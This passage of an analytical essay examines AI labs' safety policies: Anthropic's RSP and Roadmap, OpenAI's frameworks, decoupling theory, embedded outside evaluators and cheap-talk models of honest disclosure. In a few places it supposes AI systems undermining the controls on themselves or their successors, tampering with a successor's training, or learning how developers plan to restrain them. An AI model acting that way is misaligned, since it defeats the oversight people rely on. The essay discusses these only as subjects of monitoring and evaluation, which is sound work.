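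Critics also object to what labs led people to believe before they joined or invested. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views* that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI progress. This gave the impression that the company was reluctant to push AI forward. These critics say its leaders also led some early investors and prospective staff to believe that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its competitors'. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as ahead of its peers. Some employees have replied that holding back was once a priority but never a commitment. About half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligence, told Fortune that the team never received the 20% of computing power the company had promised it. A recruit who chose an employer because of such assurances has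 a complaint even if everything the company published was true when written.

### Decoupling

The critics so far have focused on what labs write, but sociologists have a theory of why it may hardly matter. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and stated policies) from what its members do all day. Organisations often adopt a structure because society considers it proper. A company with a safety department looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer. This legitimacy helps the company attract money and recruits and improves its odds of survival.

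The formal rules then interfere with the work, because they are too general for particular cases and different outsiders make conflicting demands. Enforcing the rules strictly would slow the work and expose the contradictions, so the organisation lets its practice differ from its rules, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid inspecting their work closely. They keep goals vague and count activities instead of results. Hospitals, for example, report how many patients they treat and avoid data on how many they cure. People settle practical conflicts informally, and everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. Outsiders accept this because inspection is awkward and costly for them too.

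Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan argued that the confidence people show in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may even be a reasonable way to get their best efforts. They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, government agencies, and research and development units. An AI safety team fits this description well. Its main product is the absence of a catastrophe, and nobody can observe the team producing that. Governments and the public also badly want to hear that the team exists. On this theory, one would expect a lab to hire respected researchers, publish a careful policy and count completed evaluations, while the safety staff bargain with product managers over each launch. One would also expect the staff to be mostly sincere and managers to be wary of outside inspectors.

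Interviews with AI ethics staff at technology companies are consistent with this account. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them in such roles. Their colleagues were usually friendly and agreed that the work was important, but product managers controlled the time and money, and launch dates took priority. Ethics staff often arrived after a model had been trained, when changes were expensive. Companies also rewarded measurable growth, which ethics work rarely produced, and reorganised so often that one intern had three bosses in three months. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, spoke to 26 professionals and found that many had established standard reviews, documents and tools but had little influence over product direction. They did best when they could present a concern as one about regulation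 or product quality, so other concerns tended to lose out.

The samples are small groups of volunteers who worked mainly on problems such as fairness, at companies that were not founded to work on AI safety. Anthropic's jailbreak work went differently. It had backing from leaders, early involvement and a target that counted, which is much of what Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted. A lab can therefore reduce decoupling, at least where it can measure the outcome.

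Ali and colleagues, drawing on the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguish a policy that staff ignore from one that staff follow without achieving its purpose. The second problem may survive publication. Public scrutiny makes the first embarrassing, so organisations under pressure tend towards the second. A lab might run every test in its framework on schedule, document the results and still learn little about the danger that prompted the tests. Public pressure can ensure that staff run the tests, but somebody still has to ask whether they are the right ones.

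### What outsiders can check

Anyone with the documents can check whether OpenAI named extinction, whether it repeated its 2023 warning about supervision, and whether its 2025 account of GPT-2 matches the one it gave a year earlier. They can also see that *Core Views* covers incentives only thinly. The critics are largely right on these points, though they sometimes left out qualifications.

Showing that OpenAI softened a passage for customers or officials would require earlier drafts, comments on them or testimony from someone who took part. Brundage could provide some of that evidence for the release of GPT-2, but he had left before OpenAI wrote the statement and could only ask why it took the form it did. Claims about what leaders told recruits rest on people's memories of private conversations, unless somebody kept notes. To tell whether a set of research bets is really one plan, one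 would need to examine budgets and which projects managers cancel.

Outsiders are the least able to detect decoupling, since by definition the formal documents look fine. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that labs need internal auditors because the high cost of pausing development strongly tempts them to comply only on the surface. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), few outsiders have assessed whether labs follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and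 no standard external audit exists. Anyone who suspects decoupling at a particular lab therefore depends mostly on what its current and former staff will tell them.

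## The case for separate documents or outside inspection

Karnofsky came to think that Anthropic was using the early RSP's single scheme of thresholds and safeguards as a recommendation to the world about what would make AI safe, a framework for assessing risk in public, and a plan for a single company. He concluded that each of these needed its own document.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical of written promises. He would rather have well-informed people inside and outside the company look closely at what it is doing.

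### Three jobs in one policy

A recommendation to the world can describe what safety requires, however expensive, but a company plan has to describe what its staff can do in the time they have. The research organisation RAND has defined a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights, and it describes that level as "currently not possible". This is useful advice for governments because it shows that companies will need their help, but it is much less useful to a security engineer deciding what to build this quarter.

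The plan also interfered with the risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced a pause, so Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed it, or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgment, but the evidence was ambiguous enough to allow one. Anthropic acknowledged that by early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial.

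Staff sometimes disagreed about what the policy required, though working guidance is supposed to settle such questions. Some thought ASL-3 security meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the broader goal unrealistic for the time available, and thinks Anthropic could probably have met the narrower one without some of the work it did.

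### How version 3 divides the work

Since February 2026, the RSP has contained a table with separate columns for capability thresholds, a summary of Anthropic's own plans, and its recommendations for the whole industry.

For AI that helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's plans nearly match the recommendations. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard.

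Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans are much further apart for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and show that the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, couldn't do so either. Anthropic's plan for that threshold consists of experimental security projects, central records of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on its safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review. Anyone who compares the two can see how far the plan falls short of what the company thinks safety would take.

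Anthropic explains the gap by arguing that if one careful developer stopped to meet the full standard alone, it might leave the field to less careful ones. It promises to delay its most capable models mainly if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have shown that they can contain the risk.

Anthropic now assesses risk in its Risk Reports. Every three to six months, it must describe the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest in these reports, because they no longer have to prove that the company has met a standard. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on comparisons with competitors, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term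 Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

The Roadmap is the company plan. Karnofsky thought Anthropic couldn't use it alongside the old list of required safeguards, because teams wouldn't know which to work from. The new arrangement has not entirely removed this problem. In the RSP, Anthropic still calls its industry-wide recommendations the "north star" for planning its own safeguards, so staff who disagree about how ambitious those safeguards should be can appeal to either text.

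### Choosing a goal

Karnofsky thinks a public goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, so that the work is still worth doing if the company changes its mind about what the dangers are.

His concern comes partly from the ASL-3 security work. The RSP led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, since the weights are such large files that a thief would need time to copy them. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull fixes that would have helped against all sorts of attacks.

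When Anthropic wrote the Roadmap, it therefore asked who would need to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it could be done. It also asked in what circumstances it might regret promising the goal because the same effort would have reduced risk more elsewhere.

One goal in the first Roadmap was to set up comprehensive central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This is ambitious because it affects every team that does such work. It also does well on Karnofsky's last condition, because the same records might expose a thief, a dishonest employee or a model that tampers with its successor's training, and Anthropic doesn't have to know in advance which is most likely. It is harder for an outsider to judge whether the goal is achievable, which is a good reason to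 ask the people who would have to do it.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the change after a negative first reaction. The old policy had committed Anthropic to later safety levels it never properly defined, whereas outsiders can judge whether the Roadmap's near-term goals are realistic and how far the company has got. Their main reservation was that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". They suggested that it could also promise minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap. That would help the staff too, because when nobody is assigned to a goal, they have to fit it around their other work.

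### A separate text for the law

OpenAI has written a separate document for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of new laws on frontier AI, including California's and the European Union's. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

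| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with frontier AI laws |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident |
| Capability levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
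| Oversight | Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework | Legal department oversees updates |

The two texts have a good deal in common. OpenAI uses much the same test in both for whether a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. But the texts define severe harm very differently. An accident that killed 100 people would count as severe under the legal framework but fall far short of the other framework's threshold. An employee who asks whether a risk is severe enough to matter needs to know which framework applies.

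OpenAI's description of the two roles fits what it has done since. It classified Astra under the Preparedness Framework in September. Staff also write reports on particular models under that framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that OpenAI's Safeguards Reports would "guide deployment decisions" and that the Safety Advisory Group would review them before advising the leadership. These reports are closer to daily decisions than either framework is.

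OpenAI also has an internal plan for responding to safety incidents, with definitions it describes as "optimized for operational decision-making". Staff use the plan to judge how serious an incident is and whom to notify, then analyse whether the law requires a report to the authorities. This is probably the best argument for separate documents, because people trying to contain a misbehaving model need definitions they can apply quickly, which may differ from those in the law.

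Anthropic similarly wants its RSP to concentrate on the measures it considers most important, and deals with its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

### When the texts drift apart

Somebody has to keep separate documents consistent. OpenAI's legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs releases. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, so its lawyers will have to check that the reference still makes sense. OpenAI has promised to reassess the legal framework at least once a year, but the Preparedness Framework could change between those reviews.

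A bigger problem is that outsiders may see only the safer text. OpenAI's legal framework for European law is a public summary of a longer document. Anthropic redacts its Risk Reports for the public, and since July 2026 it has also kept the complete version from some of its staff. The RSP used to require Anthropic to give unredacted reports to everyone with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must receive them, and the rest of that group gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. Two colleagues may therefore be working from different accounts of the same risk.

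If a lab wrote a frank assessment for insiders and a reassuring one for everyone else, public pressure would act on the reassuring text while staff worked from the frank one. Anyone can compare OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm because both are public, but checking a public summary against a confidential original requires access to the original. Dividing documents by purpose and publishing all of them therefore seems safer than giving each audience its own version.

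Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report and aim to explain each one briefly. Each report must also cover changes to the Roadmap, missed goals and noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, which makes it harder for one document to contradict another unnoticed. The company counts on employees with the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. But it has to bring in an outside reviewer only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions.

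### Shah's objection to promises

Shah gave his view in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, before Anthropic replaced its old policy. He spoke for himself rather than for Google. He used "commitment" to mean a company writing down what it will do and adding that it won't change its mind. He compared this to Odysseus tying himself to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

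He objects that the best course of action changes as research advances. His example is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Two or three years earlier, many safety researchers had wanted to add more papers and blog posts on AI alignment to that collection, because they expected a model that knew the subject better to be more useful for alignment research.

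Shah said that opinion had since nearly reversed, and that researchers would now rather filter such material out. A model that reads a lot about malicious AI may learn to act like one, and could do so after poor training or in response to an unfortunate prompt. It may also learn in detail how its developers plan to restrain it, which would help it evade them if it were misaligned. A lab that had committed itself to the earlier advice would now be making its models less safe by keeping that commitment.

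The example is persuasive about technical methods, and Anthropic has had a similar experience. Its first RSP specified how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities during tests. Anthropic replaced this with a more general requirement in 2024 because it had found that specific methods can become outdated.

The case against promises about procedure is weaker. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether a company could at least commit to giving qualified auditors access. Shah thought this was better but could still backfire, because an auditor with weaker security than Google's might leak findings about weapons, or research that would speed up competitors. These are good reasons to word the promise carefully, but they don't show that a company should make no promise.

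Shah also distrusts written rules in general. People write them before they have seen the evidence, and the rules can't adapt afterwards. He thinks people who want to get round a rule will manage it, unless the rule is so strict that it puts a huge burden on companies, which then won't accept it. He also expects companies to drop promises they no longer want to keep, and cites the weaker language in later versions of the RSP.

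He would rely instead on people who understand the details. According to Wiblin's summary, Shah thinks the main difficulty is carrying out safety work within a company's competing constraints, rather than working out what to do. Google's Gemini model, for example, has to follow instructions, speak many languages, run quickly, behave safely and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. Improving one of these can unexpectedly damage another. A researcher is unlikely to learn from a public document which safety change can be made to the current model without such damage, but might learn it from a colleague who works on that model.

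### Caution and trust

Shah sees some value in what companies publish. He finds Google's statements easier to trust than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Google is "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing. Its staff ask whether a practice is a good idea and whether the company is ready to continue it. Critics called the first Frontier Safety Framework weak and noted that it never used the word "commit", but Shah thought it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do.

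He works for Google, so he isn't neutral, but his reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A company that promises less will break fewer promises. Employees can also plan around a modest statement that their managers intend to follow, but not a grand one they will abandon. But if Google's staff publish only what they are sure the company will continue, readers will miss useful information, such as the plans staff are still debating and the protections they want but can't yet afford. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations contain this sort of information.

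Wiblin raised the more basic problem that outsiders either don't trust Shah's colleagues or can't tell whether they should, whereas Shah knows them and has reason to expect them to act sensibly. Outsiders also need something definite to ask for. It is very hard to campaign for good judgement, but a campaigner can demand a particular safeguard and check whether the company introduces it.

Shah's description of his job gives outsiders further reason to worry. His team's role is advisory. If he thinks a launch is unsafe, he tells his manager, who can recommend against it, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. Shah regards this as healthy because he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information rather than opposing them. An outsider may reply that well-informed staff offer little protection if their superiors can ignore their advice.

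Shah's answer is that some of the well-informed people can work outside the company. He favours giving third-party evaluators enough access to learn how things are done and having them publish reports, probably with some redactions. Until that is possible, he would settle for better scorecards. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, whose author, Zach Stein-Perlman, reads the companies' governance documents and model reports in great detail to see what the companies did and didn't do. Such a scorecard still depends on published documents.

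Wiblin suggested central banks as a model for outside evaluation, since they employ experts who monitor commercial banks and talk to them constantly. Shah said this was almost exactly what he wanted, though he wasn't sure it was politically feasible.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Less than a year later, two labs began to try it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside *embedded evaluators* ongoing access much like an employee's, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments. He too cited the supervisors who work inside banks.

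Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wanted such access partly because outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that by then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time, and that some of the most serious risks arise during that period. Many risks also depend on procedures and norms that a tester can't learn about from the finished model alone, such as whether the developer monitors every use of it and how staff respond to a warning.

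Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto what they published. Anthropic did keep the right to have certain sensitive findings redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

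Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants evaluators as well as public reports. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially valuable. Evaluators can examine this information privately and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic says they should be experts in testing frontier models and hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

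METR's first weeks showed how much the right to redact can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

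METR was at least free to disclose this. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still can't judge the missing evidence for themselves, which is a serious limitation because METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is more independent.

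OpenAI's version is narrower. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which its team will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture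 behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

It can be reasonable to delay publishing an assessor's findings, because revealing a way round a safeguard before OpenAI has repaired it would help attackers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors included time to fix findings before publication. But a delay can also hold back bad news until after a launch, so readers would need to know about the delay to judge whether security was the real reason.

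Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but was glad that the company had chosen credible assessors and worthwhile investigations without being forced to.

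A deeper objection, which applies to both labs, is that outside inspectors may not be independent. A month before the METR team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the independence rules for financial auditors. Karnofsky had also expected independence to be a problem, since many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as potential reviewers and might donate to the reviewers' organisations.

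The comparison with banking is weakest on authority. A bank's supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's staff can still embarrass Anthropic by publishing what they find, or by disclosing that they weren't allowed to, so the arrangement puts some pressure on the company. But like a published goal, it depends on the company's fear of looking bad.

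Embedded evaluators could help most with detecting decoupling. The RSP already provides for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures, but not whether those procedures work. Evaluators who share an office with the staff could learn much more about both. But to check whether a lab keeps to its practices, as Amodei proposed, they would still need a text that describes those practices clearly enough for them to recognize a breach.

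## When one message to several audiences can be honest

A clear public text is of little use to evaluators or staff if the lab has no reason to write what it believes. Outsiders can't check many of the statements in a public safety document, and the lab gives up nothing by making them. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds no one and no one can check it.

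*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why a selfish speaker may still tell the truth. The words themselves don't affect the speaker, but listeners act on them, and the speaker cares what they do. In the paper's example, a job applicant called Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing when she claims to be able.

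A lab that writes one document for everybody has a harder problem, because it may want some readers to know the truth and others not to. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives a very simple model of this situation.

### Two states and two readers

A sender knows which of two states the world is in. Two receivers know only how likely each state is and what the sender stands to gain from their choices. Each receiver must choose between two actions, one better for her in state 1 and the other in state 2.

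Suppose the sender is a lab and the receivers are its new staff and the outsiders who read its documents. The lab gains v1 if staff correctly learn that state 1 holds, and v2 if they correctly learn that state 2 holds. The corresponding gains from outsiders are w1 and w2. The lab gains 0 from an audience that believes the wrong state holds. Any of the four values can be negative, in which case the lab would rather that audience were mistaken in that state.

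Suppose staff believe whatever the lab tells them in private. In state 1, the lab gets v1 from telling the truth and 0 from lying, so it will tell the truth only if v1 is at least 0. The same holds in state 2 for v2. If either value is negative, the lab is tempted to send the same message in both states. Staff can work this out, so they ignore the message and act on what they already thought. A private message to staff is therefore credible only if v1 and v2 are both at least 0, and a private message to outsiders only if w1 and w2 are.

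In public, the lab has to tell both groups the same thing. Its payoff from telling the truth is now v1 + w1 in state 1 and v2 + w2 in state 2, and its payoff from a lie that everyone believes is still 0. The public message is credible only if both sums are non-negative.

If the lab can be honest with each group in private, it can also be honest in public, because honesty that loses it nothing with either group loses it nothing with both together. The lab may also be honest in public even though it would lie to one of the groups in private, since a large gain from honesty with one group can outweigh a small loss with the other.

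These conditions make honesty possible but don't guarantee it. If everyone ignores a speaker, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, which justifies ignoring her. Farrell and Rabin show that this outcome is always possible, but they find it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. People usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

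### A safety plan with a gap

The numbers below are illustrative. In state 1 the lab's safety plan has a serious gap, and in state 2 the plan is sound. Staff who learn of a gap can close it, but outsiders who learn of it may cancel contracts or call for restrictions.

Suppose telling staff the truth is worth 5 to the lab when the plan has a gap and 3 when it is sound, while telling outsiders the truth is worth −2 and 4. In private, the lab could tell staff the truth, but it would always tell outsiders that the plan is sound, so they would not believe it. In public, telling the truth is worth 5 − 2 = 3 when there is a gap and 3 + 4 = 7 when the plan is sound. Hiding the gap would avoid the loss of 2 with outsiders, but staff would then leave the gap open, and the lab would lose the 5. Outsiders can trust the public text because staff read it too, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call *one-sided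 discipline*.

Now suppose outsiders would react much more strongly to a gap, so that their values are (−8, 4). Admitting a gap now gives the lab 5 − 8 = −3, so it would rather hide the gap. The lab can still be honest with staff in a private memo, but its public text no longer informs anyone. This is called *subversion*, and one of Farrell and Gibbons's examples is a letter of recommendation, whose author may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

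In the remaining case, leaders are also tempted to exaggerate danger to staff, perhaps because people who think the plan is sound stop looking for problems. Let the staff values be (5, −1) and the outsider values (−2, 4). In private, the lab would always tell staff that there is a gap and always tell outsiders that there isn't, so neither group can believe it. In public, the two temptations offset each other, and telling the truth brings a total of 3 whether or not there is a gap. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

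| Staff values | Outsider values | Private memo to staff | Private briefing for outsiders | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (−2, 4) | Credible | Not credible | Credible (3 and 7): one-sided discipline |
| (5, 3) | (−8, 4) | Credible | Not credible | Not credible (−3 and 7): subversion |
| (5, −1) | (−2, 4) | Not credible | Not credible | Credible (3 and 3): mutual discipline |

Mutual discipline might help a real lab that wants to convince safety researchers that the danger is large and business customers that its product is reliable. Each group has reason to discount what the lab tells it privately, so a single document that both will read is more believable.

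### Why a lab might prefer to be vague

A lab that could be honest in public may still do better by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If he says who will get it, the other will leave, so he may keep both by saying nothing.

The same can happen under mutual discipline. Suppose that staff who hear nothing play safe and look for a gap, while outsiders who hear nothing assume that the plan is sound. The lab then prefers silence to telling the truth, whether or not there is a gap. If there is one, silence brings the lab 5 from staff and 0 from the mistaken outsiders, while the truth brings 3. If the plan is sound, silence brings 0 from staff and 4 from outsiders, while the truth again brings 3.

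The case for vagueness is weaker under one-sided discipline. If readers have the same habits, the lab gets 5 instead of 3 by staying silent when there is a gap, but 4 instead of 7 when the plan is sound. A lab choosing its policy in advance would prefer to be vague only if it thought a gap was more than 60% likely.

This suggests a motive for using broad principles in some statements of views, even if nobody planned to lie. Where the document leaves something out, staff and outsiders each make an assumption that suits the lab. However, staff then can't tell from the document whether they need to change anything.

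### What people do in experiments

Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the model in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* with 48 Princeton students who played for money. The sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent a message to one or two receivers, who then chose their actions. Uninformative messages would match the true state about half the time.

The senders behaved much as the theory predicts. In the mutual discipline game, they told the truth 94% of the time in public, compared with 43% and 63% when they spoke to each receiver alone. In the subversion game, truth-telling fell from 97% in private to 80% when a receiver with opposed interests was also listening. That is still far above the 50% the theory predicts, so the public messages still carried useful information.

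The receivers made more mistakes. In the one-sided discipline game, senders told the truth 92% of the time, but the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's acted on the message only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that receivers look mainly at their own relationship with the sender and partly ignore the other listener. If outsiders read labs' documents the same way, many will dismiss an honest text because they focus on their own conflict with the company. Subversion also damaged trust more than honesty. The friendly receiver believed the sender 97% of the time in private but only 22% of the time in public.

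Receivers were also sometimes too trusting. In the private versions of the mutual discipline game, they acted on the message more than 80% of the time, though it was often false. The model assumes that readers allow for a speaker's incentives, and new employees may not. These laboratory results therefore give some support to critics who worry that softened wording will mislead staff, even though fully rational readers would discount it.

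Receivers made fewer mistakes as the students gained experience, but by the end the students had played 20 rounds with two receivers, whereas a recruit reads her employer's safety statement once or twice. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013) also found that a public audience disciplines the speaker, though much less than the theory predicts, in an experiment that shares its title, *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, with Farrell and Gibbons's paper.

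### Where a real lab differs

Veteran employees already know whether the plan has a gap, so the public text won't change what they do. Farrell and Gibbons point out that a sender can ignore a receiver whose best action never changes. If everyone at the lab were a veteran, only outsiders could learn from the text, and with values of (−2, 4) they couldn't trust it. Partial knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because the more a receiver already knows, the less she can generally learn from the sender, according to *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*.

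The pressure to keep the public text honest therefore comes from new staff who depend on it. A fast-growing lab has many of them, but it can remove that pressure by giving them a franker internal version. This is a drawback of writing separate documents for separate audiences, because once staff no longer rely on the public one, the lab can mislead outsiders without also misleading its own people.

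Veterans can still punish a lab for lying if they resign or contradict it in public, as Miles Brundage did over GPT-2. Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave reputation out of the model, but it is easy to add. In the subversion example, telling the truth about a gap lowers the lab's payoff by 3. If the trust lost through a lie would lower it by more than 3, the lab will tell the truth. Reputation works best against lies that somebody will discover soon. A lab that overstates its defences against a danger several years away may not lose trust until much later.

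A private memo to thousands of people may also leak. In the subversion example, suppose outsiders will assume the plan is sound unless they see the memo. The lab gains 5 from staff if it writes an honest memo about the gap, but loses 8 if the memo leaks. It will write the memo only if the chance of a leak is no more than five in eight.

Leaks can badly undermine tailored messages. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a seller who sends different advertisements to three buyers. If the product is bad, the most sceptical buyer almost always gets an advertisement advising her not to buy. If she shows it to the other two, they realise that the product is bad, and the seller's expected gain from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to about 0.002. In some cases, the number of leaks that makes private messages no better than public ones grows only with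 the logarithm of the number of receivers, so going from ten receivers to ten thousand would multiply it by about four. These numbers don't apply directly to AI labs, because the seller commits in advance to a rule for what to say if the product is good or bad, and a lab's leaders rarely make such a commitment.

Some statements in safety documents aren't cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm's choice of accounting method, where the tax bill depends directly on the profit the firm reports. Similarly, when a lab declares under its frontier safety framework that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has to provide the required safeguards whether or not anyone believes the declaration. The cheap-talk model fits general statements of views better.

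### Claims that a lab can prove

A lab can prove some of its claims, for instance by publishing test results that others can reproduce. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) found that when claims can be proved, mutual discipline can no longer occur, but *mutual subversion* can. In mutual subversion, each audience would learn the truth in private, but neither learns it in public.

Suppose the staff values change to (5, −8) and the outsider values to (−8, 5), and the lab can prove whichever state holds. Staff know that the lab would gladly show them proof of a gap, so if they see none in private, they conclude that the plan is sound. Outsiders know that the lab would gladly show them proof that the plan is sound, so they take private silence as a sign of a gap. Both groups therefore learn the truth in private. But revealing the truth in public leaves the lab 3 worse off in either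 state, so it says nothing, and readers can't tell from its silence which state holds.

When the lab can prove its claims, mutual discipline disappears because proof makes it easier to be honest with each audience in private. Private communication then fails only if the lab wants its reader to be mistaken whichever state is true, and two audiences of that kind can't discipline each other.

Koessler also found that under mutual subversion the sender is always better off communicating in public. A lab in this position might favour a public forum because it can withhold its evidence there. Demanding that a lab publish its evidence may therefore achieve less than asking it to show each audience the evidence relevant to it. Embedded evaluators are one way to do this.

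### Public headlines and private details

A lab can speak both publicly and privately. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) model the state as continuous, like the severity of a gap on a scale from 0 to 1. A receiver's bias is how much more strongly she wants to respond than the sender would like. If the sender cares equally about both receivers, he writes a public message as though to one reader with their average bias. When the two biases are large but opposite, they cancel out and he can be honest in public, which is another example of mutual discipline.

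Goltsman and Pavlov show that combining public and private messages can work better than using either alone. Suppose staff want the same response as the lab, and outsiders always want a response 0.25 higher. The lab publicly announces only whether the severity is above or below about 0.73, and privately gives staff the exact figure only if it is above. The lab's average loss from badly matched responses is then about 0.129, compared with 0.135 with only public messages and 0.146 with only private ones.

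The scheme works only if the lab sometimes withholds the exact severity from staff, even though they agree with the lab. The lab would like to announce a low severity so that outsiders don't overreact. It resists because staff get the exact figure only after a high announcement, so a false low one would leave them guessing. If staff always got the figure, the public announcement would matter only to outsiders, who are too biased for the lab to be honest with.

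A published Risk Report with a fuller version for employees has the same form, a public headline with private detail. But employees get the fuller version whether or not the headline is accurate, so the lab could publish a misleading headline and still keep them informed. If the headline is honest, there must be another reason, such as employees' willingness to object.

### More than two audiences

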